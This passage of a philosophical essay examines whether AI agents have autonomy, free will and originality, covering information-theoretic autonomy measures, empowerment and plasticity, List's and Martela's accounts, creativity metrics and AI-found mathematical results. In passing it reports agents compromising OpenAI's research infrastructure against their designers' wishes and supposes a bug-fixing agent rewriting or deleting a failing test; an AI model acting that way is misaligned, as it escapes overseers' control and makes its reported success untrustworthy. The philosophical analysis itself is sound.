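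None of these deployments involves an agent that clearly revised a final goal, and it is hard to say what would count as doing so. Suppose the bug-fixing agent concludes that the failing test is mistaken and rewrites it. The agent has abandoned its final goal if that goal was to make the original test pass, but has only found a better subgoal if the goal was correct software. An observer has to know the final goal to tell which happened, and behaviour alone does not reveal it.

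Disobedience does not prove that an agent is independent of its designers either. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Such agents act against their designers' wishes, but they may still be acting on dispositions that the designers' own training produced. Similarly, a badly designed bridge collapses because of its design, even though collapse is what the engineer least wanted. Showing that an agent acted against its designers' wishes is therefore much easier than showing that it was free of their influence.

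Complete independence from designers would be a strange requirement for autonomy, since nobody chooses their own genes or upbringing. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) summarises a graded account by Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science. Boden considers how far a system's inner mechanisms mediate its response to the world, how far the system generated those mechanisms itself, and whether it can modify them from within. In the bug-fixing agent, the trained network mediates nearly everything the agent does, but a training process run by the company generated that network. The agent normally can't modify the network during a job, though it can write itself notes and instructions that change how it behaves later. Its independence from its designers is therefore high in terms of mediation and low in terms of self-generation.

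### Independence from surroundings

An investigator can measure independence from surroundings without knowing who built a system or what it is for. Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed a measure that starts by separating the system from its environment. The idea is that an autonomous system's present state should help to predict its next state even for someone who already knows what the environment has been doing. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, write it as

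autonomy = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₘ).

Here Sₙ is the state of the system at step n, Eₙ is the state of the environment, and m is how far back the investigator looks. The conditional mutual information I(X ; Y | Z) is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z.

For example, suppose a thermostat closes its switch below 19 degrees, opens it above 21 and leaves it alone in between. Someone has disconnected the boiler, so the switch cannot affect the room. Below 19 or above 21 degrees, the temperature alone fixes the next state of the switch, and the present state adds nothing. Between 19 and 21 degrees the present state settles the matter, which is worth one bit if the switch is closed half of that time. If the room spends half its time in this middle range and the investigator looks only at the current temperature (m =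 0), the thermostat's autonomy is

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 bits.

This half bit disappears if the investigator looks far enough back in the room's temperature history. If the room was cold when it was last outside the middle range, the switch must now be closed. The thermostat appeared independent only because its state depended on earlier temperatures.

Albantakis points out that, given a long enough history, the measure may capture only random noise in the system's own parts. The same problem arises when the measure is applied to the bug-fixing agent. The agent may respond differently to the same failing test an hour later because it has noted which files it has ruled out. But those notes record what it read in the files. An investigator who knew everything the agent had read would be uncertain about its state only because of random draws made during text generation. Noisier text generation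 could then raise the score, and hardly anyone would call that more autonomy. Albantakis argues that memory should count toward autonomy, since it frees a system from responding only to the immediate situation.

Albantakis's experiments also show that a network's autonomy score depends heavily on how autonomy is measured. She compared 97 small neural networks that had been evolved in simulation to follow a path. For some of them, the symbols for left and right changed meaning from trial to trial, so the network had to remember the current meaning. Using four steps of sensor history, she found about one bit of autonomy in the networks that needed this memory and close to none in the others, and networks with the same task scored almost alike. She then calculated a causal version of the measure, which uses what the network does when an experimenter sets its units to every possible state. On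 this version, networks with the same task differed considerably. She concludes that two systems with equivalent behaviour can differ widely in autonomy, because autonomy depends on how each one produces the behaviour.

Autonomy is also harder to measure when the system affects its environment, as most useful agents do. The bug-fixing agent edits a function and then reads the test result that its edit caused. An investigator who holds the test result fixed will credit the agent's next step to the surroundings, although the agent's own earlier state caused that result. For a system with full control of its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues therefore drop the environment from the formula and use I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ). When system and environment influence each other, the observed correlations do not show which side caused them. A causal version of the measure can settle this if one knows how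 the two interact, but it still fails when they produce an outcome only in combination.

The formulas can give very different scores for the same agent. Suppose the bug-fixing agent works on two files, staying with the current one when a test passes and moving to the other when it fails. The tests fail at random half the time. Neither the current file nor the test result alone helps predict the next file, but together they determine it. The formula that accounts for the environment therefore gives 1 bit, while the one that leaves it out gives 0. As Ingel and colleagues show, only the first formula counts information that arises from the combination of agent and environment. Both formulas give 1 bit for a metronome that swings left and right regardless of what happens around it.

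### Controlling the surroundings and responding to them

A metronome is as independent of its surroundings as a machine can be, but it would make a useless agent because it responds to nothing. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) measure an agent's influence on its environment separately from the environment's influence on the agent.

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined the older measure, empowerment, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. It is the information-theoretic capacity of an agent's actuation channel, meaning the most information the agent's actions can carry into what it later senses. A car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank because its driver can bring about more outcomes.

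Plasticity is the reverse, the most information that an agent's observations can carry into its later actions. Let Aᵢ be the agent's action at step i and Oᵢ the observation that follows it. Over n steps,

empowerment = max over agents of Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to n,

plasticity = max over environments of Σ I(O₁…Oᵢ₋₁ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁), for i from 2 to n.

Each term in the empowerment sum measures how much the agent's actions so far reveal about the latest observation, beyond what earlier observations already revealed. The plasticity sum is the same with actions and observations swapped. The maximum is taken over whichever agents or environments the investigator allows. For a fixed agent and environment, there is nothing to maximise, and the sums give the information that actually flows. Abel and colleagues also give a more general formula that lets the actions and observations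 come from different stretches of time.

An agent that always issues the same command has zero plasticity. If the system receiving the bug-fixing agent's commands does not execute them, the agent has zero empowerment, however capable it is. An agent's empowerment, like its engineering autonomy, therefore depends partly on how its surroundings are set up.

In a fully deterministic environment, every agent has zero plasticity, because its actions already determine what it will observe and the observations give it no new information. The bug-fixing agent responds to test results, but its plasticity is positive only if the investigator treats something it reads, such as the bug it has to fix, as a random draw from many possibilities. Similarly, an agent that follows a fixed rule without randomness has zero empowerment, unless the investigator also counts what other agents could have done in its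 place.

Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. In their formal setting, the agent and the environment each turn a history into a next symbol, so the labels can be swapped. When Alice and Bob play poker, Bob's plasticity is Alice's empowerment over him. In the same way, the programmer's control over the bug-fixing agent is the agent's plasticity toward her. At Feng and colleagues' level 5, that plasticity is zero once she has made her request, leaving aside the off-switch, while the agent's plasticity toward test results may be large. The same formula can therefore give a low value for the user and a high one for the surroundings.

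### Why an agent cannot have the most of both

Abel and colleagues also prove that, for one agent in one environment over the same stretches of time, empowerment and plasticity together cannot exceed a fixed limit. The argument has three steps:

1. The mutual information between all the actions and all the observations measures everything that either reveals about the other.
2. This total divides without remainder into the information that flows from actions to later observations and the information that flows from observations to later actions. These two flows are the agent's empowerment and its plasticity.
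3. The total cannot be larger than the information that the actions alone could carry, nor than the information that the observations alone could carry.

A sequence of symbols can carry at most its length multiplied by the logarithm of the number of possible symbols. Over equal stretches of n steps, therefore,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ the smaller of n × log₂(number of possible actions) and n × log₂(number of possible observations).

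Abel and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, empowerment alone reaches this limit for some pair of agent and environment, and plasticity alone reaches it for another pair. In each case the other quantity must be zero.

They illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms numbered 0 to n. Each room has a light and a lever, and the mouse sees only the light in its own room. At each step it can move to a neighbouring room or pull the lever. In room i, a pull changes the light with probability i/n, and otherwise a coin toss decides whether the light is on.

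In room 0 the lever does nothing, and every change in the light gives the mouse new information. In room n the lever fully controls the light, but the mouse learns nothing about the coin from the light. If the coin's bias slowly drifts, a mouse that stays in room n and works the lever will never find out. As the room number rises from 0 to n, the mouse gains control and loses information. Since the light is either on or off, ten observations can carry at most ten bits, and any part of this that the mouse determines by pulling the lever cannot also be new information to it. The room only limits how much empowerment and plasticity the mouse can have, so a mouse in room 0 that ignores the light has neither.

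The trade-off can disappear if plasticity and empowerment are measured over different stretches of time. The mouse can watch the light in room 0 for an hour and then walk to room n and control it. Similarly, the bug-fixing agent reads error logs first and edits code later, and its plasticity while reading doesn't limit its empowerment while editing. The limit also doesn't apply to potentials maximised separately, since an agent might be able to respond fully in one environment and have full control in a different one.

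Language-model agents are probably far from the limit in practice. If a model chooses each fragment of text from a vocabulary of 100,000, each fragment can carry up to log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits, and a message of a thousand fragments can carry up to about 16,600 bits. An agent that uses only a small part of this capacity can gain control and responsiveness together. For example, when the programmer gives the bug-fixing agent a tool for running tests, the agent can cause more to happen and has more to react to.

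The theorem nevertheless rules out defining autonomy as the greatest possible control over the surroundings combined with the fullest possible response to them, because no agent can achieve both over the same stretch of interaction. If autonomy meant control alone, the ideal agent would be the mouse in room n, which never learns about the coin. If it meant only a lack of response to the surroundings, the ideal would be the metronome. A balance between control and responsiveness sounds more sensible, but we can't derive the right balance from the formulas, and it presumably depends on the task.

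Abel and colleagues propose a more modest criterion, for agency rather than autonomy. They speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its empowerment and plasticity are both above zero. This criterion excludes the metronome, but a thermostat with a working boiler seems to pass if one counts what its switch could do, because the switch affects the room and the room's temperature affects the switch.

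## Free will as alternatives and control over action

The thermostat may pass Abel and colleagues' test for agency, but hardly anyone would say that it fires the boiler of its own free will. List proposes a checklist that explains the difference. On his account a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- intentional agency: it acts toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires;
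- alternative possibilities: it sometimes has different courses of action to choose from;
- causal control: its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

This is functional free will. List leaves out two stronger powers that sceptics sometimes include in the term: the power to break the laws of nature and control over everything that ever shaped one's character. A judge deciding whether a defendant acted freely requires neither power, but asks whether he planned the harm or caused it while sleepwalking. List thinks his three conditions distinguish these cases as the judge would, and he adds that people who act from compulsion or while drunk also fail at least one condition.

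Some philosophers would drop the second condition. Dennett gives the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly refused to withdraw his criticism of the Roman Catholic Church, saying he could do no other. People regard his refusal as a free choice even though he said he had no alternative. List answers that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. If List is right, a firm commitment does not remove an option, so a bug-fixing agent that never deletes a failing test may still be able to delete one.

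### Why an agent would have to have options

List argues that anyone who explains a system's behaviour by treating it as an intentional agent has already assumed that it has options. Such an explanation has three steps:

1. The system has a choice between several possible actions.
2. It evaluates them, quickly or slowly, in the light of its goals.
3. It chooses one of them on that basis.

Political scientists explain votes by citing people's beliefs and goals, and economists explain purchases the same way. If someone asks why the bug-fixing agent patched a faulty function instead of replacing the whole library, the answer cites what the agent believed about the fault and what it wanted to achieve. If the agent could only have patched the function, its beliefs and goals don't explain why it did that instead of something else. List points out that people who want an AI system to explain itself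 usually ask for a contrast of this kind, such as why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping.

The argument shows only what the explainer has to assume, so List needs a further principle to conclude that the options are real. He takes it from the philosophy of science: if our best explanations require something, and it fits with the rest of science, we have good reason to think it exists. Physicists accept particles and fields on these grounds. But a chess player may say that a program could have taken her queen while knowing that it would make the same move every time from that position. She may mean only that the capture was among the moves the program scored, which is a much weaker claim than that the program's future was open.

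### How a deterministic machine could have alternatives

If a program's present state fixes what it does next, it seems never to reach a fork. List's answer depends on how finely one describes the state. Imagine a machine with two fine-grained states, s₁ and s₂, and two strict rules:

s₁ → a

s₂ → b

Nothing here is random. Now describe the machine in a coarser vocabulary that does not distinguish s₁ from s₂ and calls both of them S. Philosophers call s₁ and s₂ the realizers of S, as many different arrangements of molecules are realizers of one temperature. In the coarser vocabulary the rule is

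S → a or b.

The fork appears when we describe the same machine more coarsely. List (2023), in *Agential possibilities*, calls an outcome physically possible if the fine-grained state allows it and agentially possible if the coarse state allows it. In the bug-fixing agent, the coarse state S might be believing that a function returns the wrong date, wanting the test to pass and considering two repairs. Many different patterns of numbers in the network could realize S, and some would lead to the patch and others to the new library.

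Critics reply that the second possibility comes only from ignoring some of the facts. *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) compares List's model to a video game. Two scenes seem to be available to the player, but the code now running leads only to the first. Slightly different code would have looked the same on screen so far and led to the second. A player who learned this would be right to think that the second scene was never open to her. Jesús Zamora makes a similar comparison with the weather in a comment on List's Brains Blog post, *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*. Readings of temperature and pressure do not settle whether it will rain tomorrow, but this may show only that the readings are incomplete. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) uses a probabilistic model to argue that physical determinism does rule out acting otherwise at the level of agency.

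List replies in the post that determinism is always determinism at some level of description. If a coarse state does not determine the next coarse state, the future is open at that level, even if a finer description would determine it. He adds that there may be no lowest level to appeal to, since one can consistently describe an endless series of levels that alternate between deterministic and indeterministic.

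Both sides agree about what the toy machine does but disagree about what to hold fixed when asking what an agent could have done. *No Easy Compatibilism* is right that List needs to justify leaving out the difference between s₁ and s₂. His justification is that the sciences of behaviour leave it out too, which will satisfy only people who already think those sciences are the final authority on what agents can do.

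Holding everything fixed is only a thought experiment with people, but an engineer can do it with a program by saving its exact state, turning off random sampling and running it again. Apart from small rounding differences in the hardware, the agent will make the same edit every time, so it has no alternative in the physical sense, and List never claimed that it did. To look for alternatives in List's sense, the engineer could give the agent many versions of the task that leave its beliefs and goals the same but differ in trivial details, such as the order of the files, and see whether it sometimes chooses the other repair.

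This experiment shows a difficulty with predictable agents. List says that he dislikes alcohol and that his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but that he still has a choice. If every realizer of S in the toy machine led to a, the coarse description would not branch either. For b to be an option, at least one realizer has to lead to b, or "option" has to mean something other than a branch in the model. The same applies to the agent that never deletes a failing test.

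### McCarthy on what a robot can do and what it knows it can do

An older account by McCarthy (2000), one of the founders of AI research, gives free will another meaning. He wanted to design free will into robots because he thought it would make them more useful. He distinguished the results an agent can achieve in a situation from the agent's knowledge of what it can achieve, so a robot may have many choices but know little about them.

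McCarthy defines what a machine can do by picturing the world as a system of machines that send each other signals. The investigator replaces one machine's outgoing signals with any sequence they choose. If some sequence would bring about a result, the machine can bring it about. In a simplified version of his example, a counter starts at 0 and adds each number it receives. A sender transmits 2 at the first step and 1 at every later step, so the counter jumps to 2 and never shows 1. If the investigator changes the first signal to 1, the counter does show 1. The sender can therefore make the counter show 1, although it never will when the system runs unaltered.

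On this definition, a perfectly predictable agent still has options. But what a machine can do depends on its position and hardly at all on what is inside it, so even a thermostat "can" heat the house all summer. McCarthy saw that this leads to odd results for people. If one cuts the signals at a person's joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If one cuts further in, where nerve signals reach the muscles, he can no longer do that, but he can ride a unicycle whether or not he has learned how. Cutting still further in, just behind whatever part of him makes decisions, gives the sensible result that he cannot dial a secret telephone number he does not know. One could continue until he can do only what he actually does, which would make the word "can" useless. McCarthy concluded that there is no single correct place to cut.

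McCarthy also thought that free will comes in degrees and kinds. A car has none, and a chess program has a little, because it lists the legal moves, scores each one and picks the best. Human players also think about the set of moves as a whole. They call a position cramped when few moves avoid disaster, and they try to cramp their opponents. McCarthy wanted robots that could notice when they had too few options and arrange to have more next time. A chess program doesn't do this by searching a million more positions, but a bug-fixing agent does something of this sort when it finds it has no permission to run the tests and asks for it.

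### Control over the action

Options are not enough for free will, since a roulette ball has 37 pockets it could land in. List's third condition requires an agent's intentions to be difference-making causes of its acts. For an intention and an act, that means two things:

1. Without the intention, the agent would not perform the act.
2. With the intention, in other similar circumstances, the agent would also perform it.

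List gives the example of raising his arm to vote yes in a committee. Without the intention to vote yes, he would have kept his arm down, and with it, he would have raised his arm even if the chair had called the vote a minute later. Whether he raised his arm depended less on the exact pattern of activity in his brain. Had a few neurons fired differently, that pattern would have been absent, but his arm would probably still have gone up.

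List's *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* adds the example of two taxi drivers, one of whom takes him to Victoria Station and the other to King's Cross. The two journeys' common features would be extremely hard to describe in physical terms. But each driver understood where List wanted to go and intended to take him there, and a different request would have produced a different journey.

Researchers can test both statements more directly on an artificial agent than on a person. Suppose the bug-fixing agent writes in its notes that it will patch the date function, and then does so. A researcher can return the agent to the moment before the edit, replace the plan with one to change the library, and let it continue. If the agent now changes the library, the first statement looks true of the written plan. If it ignores the new plan, something other than the note caused the original edit. To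 test the second statement, the researcher can restore the original plan and vary things that should not matter. If the agent still patches the function, that statement looks true as well. The maps that Arghal and colleagues decoded from their grid-walking agent did poorly on a test of this kind.

### Why random sampling adds no control

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its next fragment of text. At zero the model always picks the most probable fragment, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often. Sampling might seem to give the model real alternatives, and with them free will.

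Sampling does make more outcomes possible, but it weakens the link between intention and act. Suppose that an agent that intends to patch the function always patches it, and that without the intention it always replaces the library. Now let a coin toss decide between the two repairs in a share ε of cases. The agent patches the function with probability 1 − ε/2 if it has the intention and ε/2 if it does not. The difference the intention makes is therefore

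(1 − ε/2) − ε/2 = 1 − ε.

The difference the intention makes falls from 1 to 0.8 if chance decides one case in five, and to 0 if chance decides every case.

List makes the same point about people in *Agential possibilities*. If a random event in his brain led him to choose coffee over tea, the choice would be luck and he would have no more control than before. He holds that free will requires available options, and that an agent can have several without choosing among them at random. O'Brien's computer suppresses an implanted desire by chance, and changing the odds would not give it control either.

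Chance can still help an agent that chooses well. The bug-fixing agent may sample ten different repairs, run the tests on each and keep the best. Sampling gives the agent more alternatives, and it chooses among them by comparing the test results. If it picked one of the ten at random, it would have the same alternatives but much less control.

In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) gave language models moral dilemmas, with the temperature set to zero to remove chance, and then added complications such as personal relationships and social pressure. The models revised their judgments, and Porter concluded that a deterministic system can show a functional form of free will. The result supports the modest claim that a model's answers can change with the considerations it is given, even when nothing is random. It does not establish that the models were weighing reasons, since a model that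 gives way under social pressure may just be suggestible. Porter's criteria also include psychological discomfort at one's own inconsistency, which a written answer cannot show.

### Martela's two agents

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (*AI and Ethics*), applies the three conditions to language-model agents and concludes that such agents have functional free will. His two cases are Voyager, an existing agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a hypothetical killer drone with the cognitive abilities of present-day drones.

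Martela argues by inference to the best explanation, which means looking at what a system does and asking what we have to assume to make sense of it. He did not run an experiment on either agent. If Voyager digs for iron, for example, the natural explanation is that it wants a better tool, believes it needs iron to make one and has chosen to dig first. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela says that people have to assume the latest agents have free will to understand and predict what they do.

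The argument depends on the claim that no other explanation would do. Someone might predict much of what an agent does from its instructions and a few rules about what it usually tries next, and an argument for free will should show that the agential explanation is better than one of that kind. Spitenik can't show this because it is a hypothetical drone whose behavior is stipulated. It shows only what the three conditions would imply about such a drone. Voyager is therefore the only real case, although Martela considers his conclusion broadly applicable to current language-model agents.

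### Whether this makes free will too cheap

A chess computer considers the legal moves and picks the one that scores highest, which fits List's three steps, but he denies that it has free will. He attributes free will only where treating a system as a chooser gives a better explanation than not doing so. One can describe the computer equally well without mentioning choice, as a function that assigns a next position to each position, and the same is true of the thermostat. He thinks an AI system may qualify, as people do, if it is so complex that other explanations become impractical. He also accepts that companies and other organised groups can have free will, which some readers will take as a sign that the standard is too low.

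List seems to have relaxed that standard a little. In the abstract of the first version, from 2024, List asked whether viewing a system as an agent with choice and control was explanatorily indispensable. By March 2025, the question was whether there are good explanatory reasons to view it that way.

Which explanation is better depends partly on who is explaining. McCarthy imagined superhuman Martians who predict a chess program's moves by following the electronics. They might predict a language-model agent from its mechanism as easily as people predict a thermostat. List can say that the agent would still have free will, because he treats explanatory success only as evidence of free will. But then people's inability to follow the network's arithmetic is poor evidence, since it mostly reflects human limits. It would be better evidence if forecasts based on the agent's beliefs and goals were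 more accurate than a simple rule, such as that it always edits the file named in the error message.

Two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran press the objection further in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They accept List's conditions as necessary but think that these describe something less than free will, and they propose three levels:

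| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Functional autonomy | Pursuing fixed ends flexibly, without human intervention at the time |
| Strong free will | Also being able to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of values, which they think takes conscious experience and emotions such as guilt and pride |
| Moral responsibility | Also being sensitive to norms and able to reflect on reasons, so that praise and blame make sense |

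They place every current AI system on the bottom level. They fear that developers who could call their systems free would blame those systems for harm and escape responsibility.

That fear is reasonable, but List's account does not support the excuse. He holds that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires moral understanding. Martela agrees that free will is not sufficient, though he expects some responsibility to move from developers to agents. List's conditions also differ from functional autonomy, since none of them concerns human intervention.

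The case for requiring emotions is also weaker than it looks. The Sharif philosophers support it partly with studies of when people attribute free will to robots. Those studies are evidence about how people use the words, not about what a system needs in order to revise a goal. List thinks consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. A system might choose and control its actions without experiencing anything, and a purely passive being might have experiences without ever choosing.

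Their demand for goal revision is harder to dismiss. It draws on the philosopher Robert Kane, who requires a free agent to be the ultimate source of its own ends. However cleverly the bug-fixing agent pursues its goal, that goal came from the programmer, and most of the agent's dispositions came from training. List replies that if free will required control over one's entire history, no one could have it.

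This reply answers the demand that people create themselves from nothing, which is more extreme than Kane's. Kane thinks people make some "self-forming" choices, which the past does not determine and by which they shape their own characters. An agent that can change only its notes while it works has little opportunity to do the same. But Kane's account brings back the problem of luck, because the choices that are supposed to make a person's character her own doing are undetermined. People may not meet his condition either.

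If Kane is right, two agents with identical networks, memories and plans could differ in free will because one formed its own goals and the other was given them. Free will would then depend on an agent's history, so the term could not simply name a process inside the agent. The meaning of the state in Dennett's drinks machine depends on history in the same way.

### Whether intentional agency is a part of free will or the whole of it

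List's checklist includes intentional agency as only one part of free will, so it does not by itself support the one-process claim. It also separates free will from autonomy in the engineering sense, since the thermostat has only the latter. Free will may also be possible without such autonomy. Some AI systems act only when a person prompts them, and the philosopher Sven Nyholm therefore regards their actions as collaborations that people initiate and manage. List thinks that such a system can still have free will while it is making choices, and he compares it between tasks to a hibernating animal.

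His presupposition argument seems to make the three conditions much less independent. If every intentional agent must have options, any system that meets the first condition also meets the second. It may also meet the third, because an explanation that cites an agent's beliefs and desires is correct only if they made a difference to what it did. Exactly the same systems would then have intentional agency and functional free will.

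List's own example of compulsion counts against treating intentionality and free will as the same thing. Someone who washes his hands compulsively may believe that they are dirty and want them clean. His behaviour has an intentional explanation, yet List would not call it free. The natural reply is that an agent needs options only some of the time, as the second condition states. The hand-washer then has free will in general but does not exercise it when he washes his hands. With this reply, the argument holds only as a claim about agents over time, and a particular act can still be intentional without being free.

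Functional free will is closer to intention than the everyday idea of freedom is. The bank clerk at gunpoint could refuse, and his intention moves his hand, so he seems to pass List's test, even though most people would say he did not act freely. Anyone who uses the clerk to separate intention from free will must rely on a stronger notion of free will, one that rules out acting under threat.

Even if the same systems always met all three conditions, different parts of a system could be responsible for each. If the programmer restricts the bug-fixing agent to a single command, its beliefs and goal stay the same, but its only alternatives are to use the command or do nothing. If a faulty program instead replaces the agent's commands with random ones, the agent still has a goal and a list of candidate repairs, but it has lost control. Beliefs and goals can therefore remain when options or control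 are lost, but a system without beliefs and goals could have neither options nor control, because it could not choose.

Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, comes closer to identifying agency with having alternatives. She argues that to be an agent is to have a two-way power, the power to make a movement or not to make it. A cat that spots a mouse may be unable to resist stalking it, but the cat still settles the route, the pace and when to stop. No belief, desire or decision is enough to produce the movement, because the cat also has to act. List and Steward agree that agency needs an open future. List thinks openness at the level of agency is enough, but Steward concludes that the physical world itself must be indeterministic.

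If Steward is right, intentional agency and having alternatives are hardly separate conditions. But she also holds that only things with bodies can be agents, and that no computer has a body in the relevant sense. To use her argument for artificial agents, a defender of the one-process claim would first have to show that she is wrong about computers.

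## Originality and where new results come from

Kane requires a free agent to be the source of its own ends. Critics of computing machines have long raised a similar question about whether a machine can be the source of new results. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, but could not anticipate "any analytical relations or truths".

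In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson made two more specific complaints. He said that a machine answers only the problems people give it, and that its operator has arranged its method beforehand. Either complaint could apply to a machine without the other.

Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency", but he admitted that this was largely because he calculated hurriedly. This is a weak reply, since a pocket calculator can surprise anyone who adds carelessly. His 1951 reply was stronger. People can give a machine orders without knowing what will result, and if the program then did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated something. He also compared learning machines to pupils. A teacher enjoys a pupil's discovery but doesn't claim it as his own unless he told the pupil the result.

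The philosopher Proudfoot reads Lovelace and Jefferson as arguing about free will under another name, because both ask whether a machine is the true source of what it does. Deutsch also ties creativity to free will. On Proudfoot's reading, Turing thought the answer depends partly on how observers respond to the machine, much as an object's colour depends partly on how it looks to people. If that is right, originality is not simply a process inside the machine.

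### The Lovelace test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, turned Lovelace's remark into a test. A system passes if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some output.
2. The output comes from a process the system can repeat, and not from a hardware fault.
3. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the system produced the output from its architecture, its stored knowledge and its core functions.

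Bringsjord and Ferrucci built a storytelling program called Brutus, which fails the test because they could trace its stories back to what they had put into it. They and Bello suspected that no ordinary computer could pass, since passing might require a kind of autonomy that goes beyond ordinary causation.

If an output passes as original when the designers can't explain it, then whether a trained network passes depends on how much detail an explanation needs. The network can never pass if the designers only have to say that training adjusted it to predict text and earn rewards, because that explains everything it produces. But if they must trace an output through billions of numbers, almost everything passes, including clichés. For example, language models asked for a metaphor about time often answer that time is a river, and nobody can trace that answer in full.

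Whether a result is inexplicable also depends on what people know. If researchers learned next year exactly how a network had found a proof, the network would fail a test of inexplicability that it passes today, although the discovery itself would not have changed. And people still give a mathematician credit for an idea when she can explain how she got it.

### New to the system and new in history

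In *The Creative Mind* (1990), Boden distinguished psychological creativity, which produces ideas new to the mind that has them, from historical creativity, which produces ideas nobody has had before. If the bug-fixing agent works out a repair it has never met, the repair is new to the agent even if a programmer had already written the same lines. Boden also required a creative idea to be surprising and valuable, which rules out random strings of letters.

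She distinguished three ways of arriving at such ideas:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does.
- Exploratory creativity searches the possibilities that an accepted style or set of rules allows, as a composer does when writing a new fugue.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that ideas become possible that were not possible before. Composers did this when they gave up writing in a home key.

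A historically new result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely linked to the prime numbers, looks combinational because its ingredients were all in print. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of the function's "non-trivial" zeros lie on one particular line, and mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Anthropic describes how an unreleased version of Claude raised that figure to 67.2% by combining two recent lines of work with a paper that Bombieri published in 2000. The model did this in two sessions, writing 31 million tokens (fragments of text).

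### Measuring novelty

The usual way to measure novelty against training data is to count n-grams, which are runs of n words in a row. A researcher takes a model's output, looks up each run in the text the model was trained on, and reports the share that does not occur there. This works only for models whose training text is public. Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, add a score for quality, because gibberish would otherwise win. They take the harmonic mean of the two:

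novelty = 2 × (share unseen × quality) / (share unseen + quality).

A story with 80% unseen runs and a quality of 0.2 scores 0.32, while one with 50% unseen runs and a quality of 0.5 scores 0.5. The open models tested scored below human writers on story completion, poetry and creative uses of tools. Changing how the models generated text could make it more original, but this lowered its quality.

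*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores a text higher the less of it can be pieced together from snippets found on the web. Professional authors scored on average 66.2% higher than language models. Because the score depends on wording, it is high for an old idea in fresh words and low for a new theorem in standard phrases.

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues took open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists to get a similarity score, where 1 means identical. For 79% of the requests, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the 1,250 answers fell into two main groups,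 a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and to many language models, and found that the models' answers were much more alike than the people's.

These studies are good evidence that a model's typical answer to a short request depends more on what models have in common than on the particular model. They give little evidence about the best a model can do when it works on a hard problem for a long time. The mathematics of 2026 is a better test of that, because mathematicians can check whether a result is correct and usually know whether it is new. According to *Math after AI* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory, mathematicians prize open problems partly because solving one is the easiest way to verify that work is both novel and interesting.

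### Three mathematical results of 2026

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing, for infinitely many values of n, arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

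The grid has many pairs of points the same distance apart because its points behave like the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. Some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in many ways, and each way gives another step of the same length across the grid. Erdős used more and more primes within this number system, while the model kept the primes fixed and used an infinite sequence of larger number systems. Arul Shankar describes the change this way in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), where nine mathematicians simplify the proof and comment on it.

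OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model, not built to search for proofs, on a collection of Erdős problems. The model generated the proof in one attempt, and people then improved the exposition with help from Codex. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model and two colleagues, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, verified the result. Outside mathematicians then checked it.

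The nine disagree somewhat about how original the proof is. Shankar credits the model with "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's own. He thinks people missed it because they would have needed to doubt Erdős, spend a long time on unpromising number systems and know a specialised part of number theory. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample if asked to look for one, but nobody had a reason to ask.

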